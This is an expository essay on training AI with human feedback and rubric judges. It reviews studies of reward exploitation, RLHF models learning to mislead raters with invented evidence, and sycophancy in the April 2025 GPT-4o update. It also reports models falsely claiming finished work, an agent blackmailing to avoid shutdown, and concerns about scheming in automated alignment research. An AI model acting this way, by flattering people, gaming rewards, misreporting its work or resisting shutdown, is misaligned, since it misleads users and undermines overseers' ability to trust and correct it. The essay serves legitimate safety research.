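| Bai and colleagues | Principles about harm | 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness |
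| Gunjal and colleagues | Some reference answers, and in one test the rubrics | The reference answers that guided model-written rubrics |
| Jia and colleagues | The first version of the guideline | About 2,000 labelled pairs used to improve it |
| Bansal and colleagues | Explanations of grades | About 100 graded examples |
| Motwani and colleagues | A list of criteria | None collected for training |

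In Jia and colleagues' work, experts wrote the first guideline. A program then tried additions, deletions and changes, keeping the versions that agreed most often with the human choices in the 2,000 pairs. On one benchmark, RewardBench 2, the experts' version scored 85.4 and the edited version scored 90.7. So the experts had not fully written down the standard, and a modest number of comparisons recovered some of what they had missed.

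Gunjal and colleagues found something similar with reference answers. When o3-mini wrote rubrics from the question alone, the model trained on them scored 32.0 per cent on HealthBench. When o3-mini was also given a reference answer, the score was 35.9 per cent, slightly better than the 34.8 per cent from rubrics written by people. o3-mini was as good as the human experts at turning an answer into criteria, but worse at identifying what a good answer would contain.

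Motwani and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence for doing without human judgements, but people still chose the criteria, and the model had already been trained to follow instructions. The same model served as the judge, so whatever it had learned about plot and character determined which stories won. People also made the final judgement of whether the method had worked.

A rubric together with an AI judge is not the formal specification that Shah and colleagues thought nobody could write for these tasks, because people still write only part of the rule. As with a reward model, the rest comes from training, which determines how the judge applies terms like "wise" or "clear plot". Written criteria also count as human feedback in Shah and colleagues' broad sense, so they add to human feedback instead of replacing it.

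Designers now need different amounts of each kind. Jia and colleagues used the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 to beat the scalar reward model, which had learned from 26 million preference pairs. Their system used about 2,000 human choices and a page or more of advice, in addition to Qwen3's existing training.

### How closely AI judges agree with people

A criterion is useful only if the judge applies it as its author meant it. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this on students' answers to four college chemistry questions. People had already marked the answers against 27 yes-or-no criteria. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, gave the same mark as the human grader in 78.0 per cent of 819 decisions. When given five marked answers as examples, it agreed in 80.7 per cent.

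In an earlier study, RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model, had reached 86.8 per cent after training on human marks for these questions. The written criteria evidently did not fully describe how the graders applied them. Examples supplied some of the missing information, and a larger set of marks supplied more.

Judges agree less where the criterion is fuzzier. Rao and Callison-Burch had two language models mark reports from AI research assistants against 931 criteria that AI researchers had written. The two models gave the same verdict 78.5 per cent of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.53, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what guessing would produce. They disagreed on about 15 per cent of criteria about listing items or going into depth, but on 28 per cent of those calling for critical analysis. One judge gave OpenAI's research assistant 62 per cent of the available points,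 and the other gave it 77 per cent.

AI judges also have biases, and training could reward responses that fit them. In a set of 100 artificial chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash was too generous on average. It identified 70 per cent of the responses that were too short but only 14 per cent of those that were too long. The labels were also artificial, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern. A policy trained on such a judge would often be penalised for responses that are too short but rarely for ones that are too long.

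Rubrics make AI judges more accurate. Gunjal and colleagues gave judges pairs of answers, one approved by health practitioners and the other an altered version of it. Judges of every size chose the approved answer more often with a rubric, and the smallest judges improved most. Training with a better judge can also produce a better model. In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with four different judges, and its HealthBench score ranged from 60.3 with the weakest judge to 66.4 with one of the strongest.

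### What a list of criteria leaves out

Stiennon and colleagues could tell their raters which qualities a summary should have, but had no firm rules for trading them off. Weights in a rubric are such rules, but labelling criteria by importance clearly didn't help in one of Gunjal and colleagues' tests. A model trained on the complete rubrics scored 37.2 per cent on HealthBench, and one trained on rubrics without the importance labels scored 38.8, a small difference that may be chance. Cutting the rubrics down to their essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9, so the other criteria were more useful than the labels.

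Rubrics can also list pitfalls, or mistakes to avoid. Leaving these out made no difference to the score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest this is because the model writing the rubric has to predict mistakes, which is hard without experience of the task. A rubric written before anyone has seen a response has the same weakness as the CoastRunners score, whose designers had not thought of the lagoon.

For this reason, Jia and colleagues give the judge both responses before it writes any criteria. It first lists how they differ and then decides which differences matter. When the judge had to write its criteria from the question alone, its score on RewardBench 2 fell from 90.7 to 86.2. People comparing two attempts also benefit from seeing both before they decide what matters.

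Model-written criteria can also be wrong. One of Gunjal and colleagues' science questions asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and how "immulcifiers" (probably a mistake for "emulsifiers") would affect solubility. The one-sentence reference answer says only that the acid dissolves better in ethanol. From this, o3-mini produced seven criteria, one of which has a weight of 4 and requires an explanation of how immulcifiers work. A student could probably get those points by bluffing, but would risk losing them by pointing out that immulcifiers don't exist.

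### Policies that exploit a rubric

When a judge marks a fixed set of responses, an occasional error does little damage. But Yu and colleagues point out that in training, any systematic error becomes an incentive. If the judge gives points for bluffing, for example, the policy will bluff more often.

Motwani and colleagues measured how quickly this happens with stories. Under a fixed rubric, the judge's scores rose steadily to near the maximum, but the stories' win rate against the untrained model's stories stopped improving after a few hundred steps. The model's writing became less varied and more repetitive, and a few stories contained stray words in other languages. The rubric was a proxy for quality, and training kept raising the score after it had stopped tracking improvement, as Gao and colleagues had found with learned reward models.

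A second experiment shows the process for a single criterion. The researchers trained separate models for 200 steps, each on one criterion such as plot coherence or character development. Performance on the chosen criterion kept improving, but the overall quality of the stories improved only for about the first 100 steps and then declined. A coherent plot makes most stories better, but a model can evidently keep making its plots more coherent while the rest of the story gets worse. Motwani and colleagues therefore add a new criterion every 100 steps. The old criteria stay in the reward, so the model cannot abandon them, but it has less time to find ways of exploiting any one of them.

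Exploitation is harder to see when the test resembles the reward. Li and colleagues had language models write rubrics for about 110,000 questions and trained a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on them. The version trained for medicine scored 69.3 on HealthBench, ahead of the 67.2 OpenAI reported for GPT-5, a far stronger model overall. The version trained for science scored 58.5 on GPQA-Diamond, where GPT-5 scored 85.7. The medical version may have learned to give good health advice, since its training concentrated on that. But HealthBench and the training both reward an answer for each point on a list, so a habit of mentioning everything a grader might look for would raise the score whether or not it helped a patient.

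Engineers can make grading harder to exploit by limiting what the grading models see. Yu and colleagues hide the correct value from the model that copies values out of a response, because it might otherwise report the correct value when the response contains a wrong one. They also hide the picture from the judge, because a judge that can see the answer there may give credit for something that isn't in the response. Both steps reduced the number of bad responses that earned points.

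Bansal and colleagues instead checked for exploitation after training. Two language models that had not been used in training rated the final answers from 1 to 10 without seeing the rubric. Rescaled to between 0 and 1, the average rating rose from 0.743 to about 0.755 when the rubric was part of the reward. Both models rated every system trained on the rubric above the one trained without it, so the improvement was not limited to the judge used in training. However, if training had exploited a mistake that all three judges make, the independent ratings would have risen along with the reward.

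## Where human judgement misleads

If a policy exploits a mistake that every judge makes, adding more judges will not reveal it, whether the judges are people or AIs. How well human feedback can teach a task therefore depends on whether people err in the same way, as well as on how many mistakes they make.

### Random and systematic error

Suppose 101 people each say whether a summary is accurate, and each is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. Now suppose the summary contains an invented statistic, and people find precise figures so reassuring that each is right only 40 per cent of the time. The majority will then be wrong about 98 per cent of the time.

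The same happens with ratings on a scale. If everyone's ratings share a bias b and also vary randomly with standard deviation σ, the average of n ratings has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/n.

Collecting more ratings shrinks only the second term.

Training then amplifies the bias. Stiennon and colleagues trained their summariser to maximise a learned score r minus a penalty, weighted by λ, for drifting from the starting model. The optimal policy multiplies the starting probability of each summary by exp(r/λ), then rescales the results to sum to one. If raters prefer the summary with the invented statistic to the accurate one 60 per cent of the time, the reward model learns to score it higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With λ at 0.05, as in their main experiments, the odds of writing the invented statistic grow by a factor of about 3,300. A model that invented a statistic in 1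 per cent of its summaries before training would do so in 97 per cent afterwards.

Training usually stops well short of that optimum but moves towards it. If raters prefer the accurate summary 60 per cent of the time, the same arithmetic favours accuracy, so careless raters can still train a good summariser. Even a slight preference for the wrong answer, if raters share it, does much more damage than frequent careless mistakes.

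### Raters who approved more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). To compare approval with correctness, they chose two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could write and run their own tests.

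For the questions, the researchers trained two models with different rewards. One used a general reward learned from the public's choices between chatbot replies. The other used a reward learned from people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests available. This imitated the raters, who had written only two or three simple tests per program in a pilot study.

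| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were barely more often correct after training than before. With the task-specific reward, raters' verdicts after training were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

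Raters also seemed more confident in their mistakes. After the model was trained on human feedback, they marked more of its wrong answers to questions as correct with 100 per cent confidence. For programs, they more often chose 75 per cent, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard. Wen and colleagues call these results preliminary. The study's payment scheme discouraged raters from answering "50 per cent", so the figures are not true probabilities.

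Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more convincing. One wrong answer quoted economic statistics, and the rater cited them as a reason for agreeing. Programs written after training had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so raters had to rely on their own tests. One of these programs passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent, and its mistake was easier to find.

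The raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier. When the researchers trained models on actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

The models had only 7 billion parameters, and raters with more time might have caught more errors. Both tasks also had checkable answers, so the researchers could tell that approval had risen without a matching rise in correctness. On a task without such answers, the same rise in approval would have looked like progress.

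### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem appeared in ChatGPT, which had a very large number of users, when OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

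OpenAI had combined several changes, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour replies that agree with them. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. It did not say how much each change contributed.

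OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The model did well on automatic tests, but none of them measured flattery. The small number of users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' approval, and later called this the wrong decision. A preference for agreeable replies had affected both the training signal and the trial meant to check the result, so the testers' vague unease was better evidence than the users' approval. OpenAI has since promised to hold back a release over such concerns even when the measurements look good, and said it was adding tests for flattery.

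Later models have improved on broader measures of behaviour. Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, describes audits in which one language model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, behaved much better in these audits than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November, did better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about the same as Opus 4.5. These scores cover many kinds of misbehaviour, so they do not show how much flattery remains. Models still tell users what they want to hear in other ways. Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2026 OpenAI test in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed impossible coding tasks in 29 per cent of samples.

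### Pooling people who disagree

Raters can also mislead a reward model without making any mistakes. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. The rater's identity is an example, because developers usually train one reward model on everyone's pooled comparisons.

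Suppose there are three summaries of the article about the heart medicine. K focuses on the kidney disease, R focuses on the company's revenue, and S is short and simple. Three groups of readers rank them as follows, and everyone within a group agrees.

| Readers | Share of raters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 40% | K | R | S |
| Shareholders | 35% | R | S | K |
| General readers | 25% | S | K | R |

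Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training on pooled comparisons ranks the options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it wins against the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair equally likely to come up. In this case the results are:

| Summary | Share preferring it to K | Share preferring it to R | Share preferring it to S | Total | Learned reward |
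|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | | 0.65 | 0.40 | 1.05 | 0.07 |
| R | 0.35 | | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.13 |
| S | 0.60 | 0.25 | | 0.85 | −0.20 |

The reward model ranks R first, K second and S third, but no group of raters ranks them in that order. It puts R above K although 65 per cent of the raters prefer K. Hiring more raters in the same proportions would not change the model's ranking.

This voting rule also gives raters a reason to misreport what they want. If the general readers pretended that K was their favourite and S their second choice, K's total would rise to 1.30 and K would win, so they would get their real second choice instead of their last.

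Pooled comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families. If these users make up 80 per cent of the total and each loses one point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, while each of the others gains 20, the average user gains 3.2 points. But four out of five comparisons go against mentioning the grant, so training removes it from the chatbot's answers. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. They also warn that a system that gives great weight to strong feelings could end up serving whoever has the most extreme ones.

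Pooling raters' judgements causes problems when the raters differ in a systematic way, such as when doctors and shareholders want different things. If the differences are only noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every option, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average benefit under mild conditions.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on data from Anthropic. In half of the comparisons, raters had picked the more helpful reply, and in the other half, the less harmful one. They trained reward models on each half separately and on both together, then tested the models with prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

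| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Matched raters' choices on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, scoring cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model in the last row predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number, and uses the low end. If an answer is helpful but harmful, the range is wide and the low end is poor. This method treats disagreement as a warning but does not settle who is right. Developers have since begun to settle some of these conflicts in writing, as OpenAI does with the chain of command in its Model Spec.

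### What a reasonable person would call fair

Disagreement is also a problem for a legal proposal in the 2021 paper. Shah and colleagues point out that legislators cannot just require AI to be "fair" or "safe", because nobody knows how to define these terms for a machine. Legislators could instead require companies, such as those that run recommender systems, to train their systems with human feedback until they match an idea of fairness that a "reasonable person" would agree with.

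Shah and colleagues' caveat about recommender systems, that feedback matches only some particular person's predictions, applies equally to fairness and safety. Suppose a law required news summaries to give the balance of facts that a reasonable person would consider fair. Two companies could truthfully say that they had asked reasonable people and still train their systems to write different summaries. A company that recruited raters in the proportions above would get R, while one that recruited 50 per cent doctors, 30 per cent shareholders and 20 per cent general readers would get K.

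The law would therefore have to specify who the judges are and how to combine their answers. Legislatures already make such decisions about juries and elections, so this may be easier than defining fairness in code. But a law about safety would also have to specify how much time and expertise the judges need, since Wen and colleagues' raters were reasonable people and still approved many programs that did not work.

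### Why approval may not indicate correctness

Bowkis and colleagues argue that no panel of raters would be good enough for some tasks, and their main case is alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Under one leading plan, AI agents will do more and more of this research. Each generation of agents helps to test the next, and the work ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are honest in this sense. They still expect the plan to go wrong, for the following reasons:

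1. Researchers cannot safely put a powerful agent in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. They have to measure stand-ins, such as its answers in honesty tests, and judge how much these reveal.
2. That judgement is a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, so reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.
3. Training on reviewers' approval rewards whatever convinces them. The errors that remain are mostly ones the reviewers do not notice.
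4. In most sciences, a later experiment exposes such errors. In this case, an assessment that is too optimistic could put a dangerous system into use before anyone finds the mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI agents' mistakes are likely to be harder to catch than those of human researchers. Agents produce more work for people to review, and some of it may depend on arguments that people cannot follow. Agents can also make mistakes that no human would. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

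Combining the results is also difficult. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that the next agent is scheming, then reads ten papers with reassuring results, each twice as likely if the agent is not scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming rise to 1,024 to one. But if all ten rest on one assumption, so that the first result guarantees the rest, the odds rise only to two to one. The probability of scheming is then 33 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, even though every result was reported correctly. Agents trained on the same data are especially likely to share assumptions.

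The second step in the argument is the hardest to test. Bowkis and colleagues support it with examples from the history of science, which show that experts can make the same mistake, but not how often alignment researchers do. They suggest measuring how often this happens with completed research projects that a model has not seen, or with questions that only experts can answer.

### Generalising from easier tasks

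If approval is a poor guide, one alternative is to train agents on related work that people can grade and hope that the skill carries over. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, so that it learns to design a new experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. They doubt this for two reasons. First, if the existing tests do not measure honesty, the agent may only learn to predict the results of bad tests. Second, someone has to grade the new experiments to find out whether the skill has carried over, and people cannot do that reliably. The fact that language models already write well does not reassure them, because people can judge writing and developers could train on those judgements directly.

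In a 2024 talk, Leike described an early experiment on this question. His former team at OpenAI trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those imperfect labels. The small model stood in for human raters, and the large one for a system more capable than they are. The large model clearly outperformed the small one on ordinary language tasks, but hardly did so at predicting which reply people would prefer. Leike took this as some evidence that plain human feedback will stop working as models surpass their raters, but he noted that people are not small models and that he was reasoning by analogy.

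### Improving the supervision

The other alternative is to help people judge better. They can split a hard question into parts that may be easier to answer, or have two AI systems debate it so that a person has to check only one disputed point. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight. Bowkis and colleagues object that some parts will still require judgement, such as how relevant an experiment is to the next agent's behaviour. They accept that splitting helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but consider it an open question whether this is true of alignment research. Someone must also combine the answers. Debate was designed for deductive arguments, in which a conclusion follows from its steps, and has no good way of combining ten probabilities that depend on one another.

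In early experiments, Leike's team trained a model to point out bugs in code, and it became better at finding bugs that people had planted. But when people used its comments to tell working programs from broken ones, they improved only slightly, and the improvement could have been due to chance.

Researchers trained one model to write correct solutions to school mathematics problems that would convince a small checking model, and a second to write wrong solutions that would convince it. As training went on, people who had 45 seconds to read the solutions judged them faster and more accurately. When the researchers trained a model only to be correct, people's accuracy fell. Training can therefore make work easier or harder to check. The method that made it easier also made the model somewhat worse at solving the problems, and it needed problems with known answers.

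### Work that looks better than it is

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described his experience using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult projects. When he gave Opus 4.5 a large task with loose instructions, it often skipped the harder parts and reported that it had finished. If he asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically said immediately that it had not. Opus 4.6 was better but still had the problem. His general impression was that models were improving faster at making their work look good than at doing the work.

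Having a second copy of the model review the work helped with simple cases. On harder projects, the first model's write-up sometimes led the reviewer to judge failed work a success. When the model cheated, it got less done but its work looked better, so reviewers' scores could be a poor guide to progress. Greenblatt suspects that the main cause is training on tasks that are hard to grade, where a confident report may score higher than an honest one.

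This is one researcher's experience, not a controlled study. Greenblatt says he pushes models close to their limits and that people who closely supervise ordinary programming would see less of this behaviour. He had not seen Anthropic's models tell direct and obviously intentional lies. He thought there was about a 70 per cent chance that the behaviour would be much rarer on tasks like his within a year, and about a 45 per cent chance that it would be almost gone. But he thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on the work that is hardest to check, where experts often disagree and checking may be little easier than doing the work.

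### Leike's case for optimism

Leike takes a more hopeful view in his January 2026 essay. He had been nervous in early 2025, when models trained heavily with reinforcement learning often cheated on tests and deceived people. By the end of the year, simple measures had worked better than he expected. For example, Anthropic added some training data to counter harmful behaviour by agents, such as blackmailing people to avoid being shut down. From Sonnet 4.5 onwards, such behaviour fell to almost nothing in its tests.

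He concedes to the pessimists that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what current models produce, and that aligning a system whose actions nobody understands remains unsolved. His team made very little progress on hard fuzzy tasks. His best guess is that the tasks for which it had correct labels did not benefit from reasoning, so its methods had little to improve.

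His first reply is that a lot of alignment research doesn't have to be fuzzy, because researchers have found ways to measure progress. In the experiment with small and large models, the measure is

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the student is the large model trained on the small model's labels, the teacher is the small model, and the ceiling is the large model trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student 70 and the ceiling 80, the student has recovered half of the gap. Automated audits similarly give a score for how well a model behaves. For other areas, Leike suggests writing a rubric, letting AI researchers optimise it, and refining it until it is hard to exploit.

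He also thinks people should aim for a model that is as good at alignment research as they are, and that they can trust to do it, rather than try to align a superintelligence themselves. People could still understand the model's work, because it would be in their own field. If people are capable of finding out how to align a superintelligence, such a model can do it too.

Researchers call the ability to choose which ideas to pursue "taste". Leike suggests training models on examples of good taste, or having them try many ideas and repeat the most interesting experiments. He says that even if neither approach works, automating the engineering would still greatly speed up researchers' work, because choosing ideas takes up only a small part of their time.

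A commenter on Leike's essay disputes the idea that researchers can separate the fuzzy work from the rest. A model that writes code for an experiment makes dozens of small judgements, such as what to plot and which patterns to report, and nobody has time to check them all. Scientists correct errors in such judgements because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, but copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes. The commenter also expects the problem to grow. Today a model can learn to explain a proof from the many explanations people have written, but once its work goes beyond anything people have done, its judgement will depend more on what raters happen to prefer.

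The reply does not answer Leike's point that people would recognise many of these judgements as bad if they looked. It does weaken his use of measurements, since someone has to decide what an audit looks for, and a language model judges the results. Rubrics have the same weakness, because a policy can learn to exploit them. Repeating experiments, as he suggests, would catch results due to luck, but not a design flaw shared by every repeat.

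The dispute is therefore largely about whether people who can read a piece of research will also notice what is wrong with it. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study could read and run the programs, and training the model on human feedback still made them worse at spotting failures. But they were students with ten minutes for each program, while Leike is thinking of specialists who could spend days on an important result. Nobody has run a comparable experiment with such specialists.

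### Measuring work that is hard to score

Recent measurements suggest that models still do worse at work of this kind. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of task that models can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On the original tasks, this length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research and that their abilities are getting harder to measure.

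Newsroom America also describes two newer METR tests that called for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The first result bears directly on automated alignment research, which would need agents to design such tests. It is also mildly reassuring, because the staff were not taken in by the work.

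Test scores may also overstate what models can do in practice. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time inside OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from benchmarks. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a commentator's calculation, and the gap has more than one possible cause. Benchmarks tend to leave out fuzzy tasks, because their designers need tasks they can grade, but real work also depends on knowledge of a company's code and habits.

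Engineers could help fill this gap by collecting tasks from their own work. Before starting a job, an engineer would save a copy of the code and write a short note about the goal. After the engineer finished, a language model would turn the note into full instructions and a list of grading criteria. An AI agent would then attempt the same job from the saved copy, and the engineer would decide whether its result could replace their own. Having just done the work, the engineer could probably decide this in less than 5 per cent of the time the job had taken.

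This would make expert judgement cheaper, and an engineer who knows where the difficulties lie should be harder to fool than a rater who has three minutes. It works less well for a strategy document or an exploratory research project, whose author may not know whether their version was any good. A test for those could instead give an agent a large project with a clear goal that it can reach only by making many good decisions. Failure would not show which decision was wrong, but the final score would depend less on whether the agent's reasoning sounded convincing.
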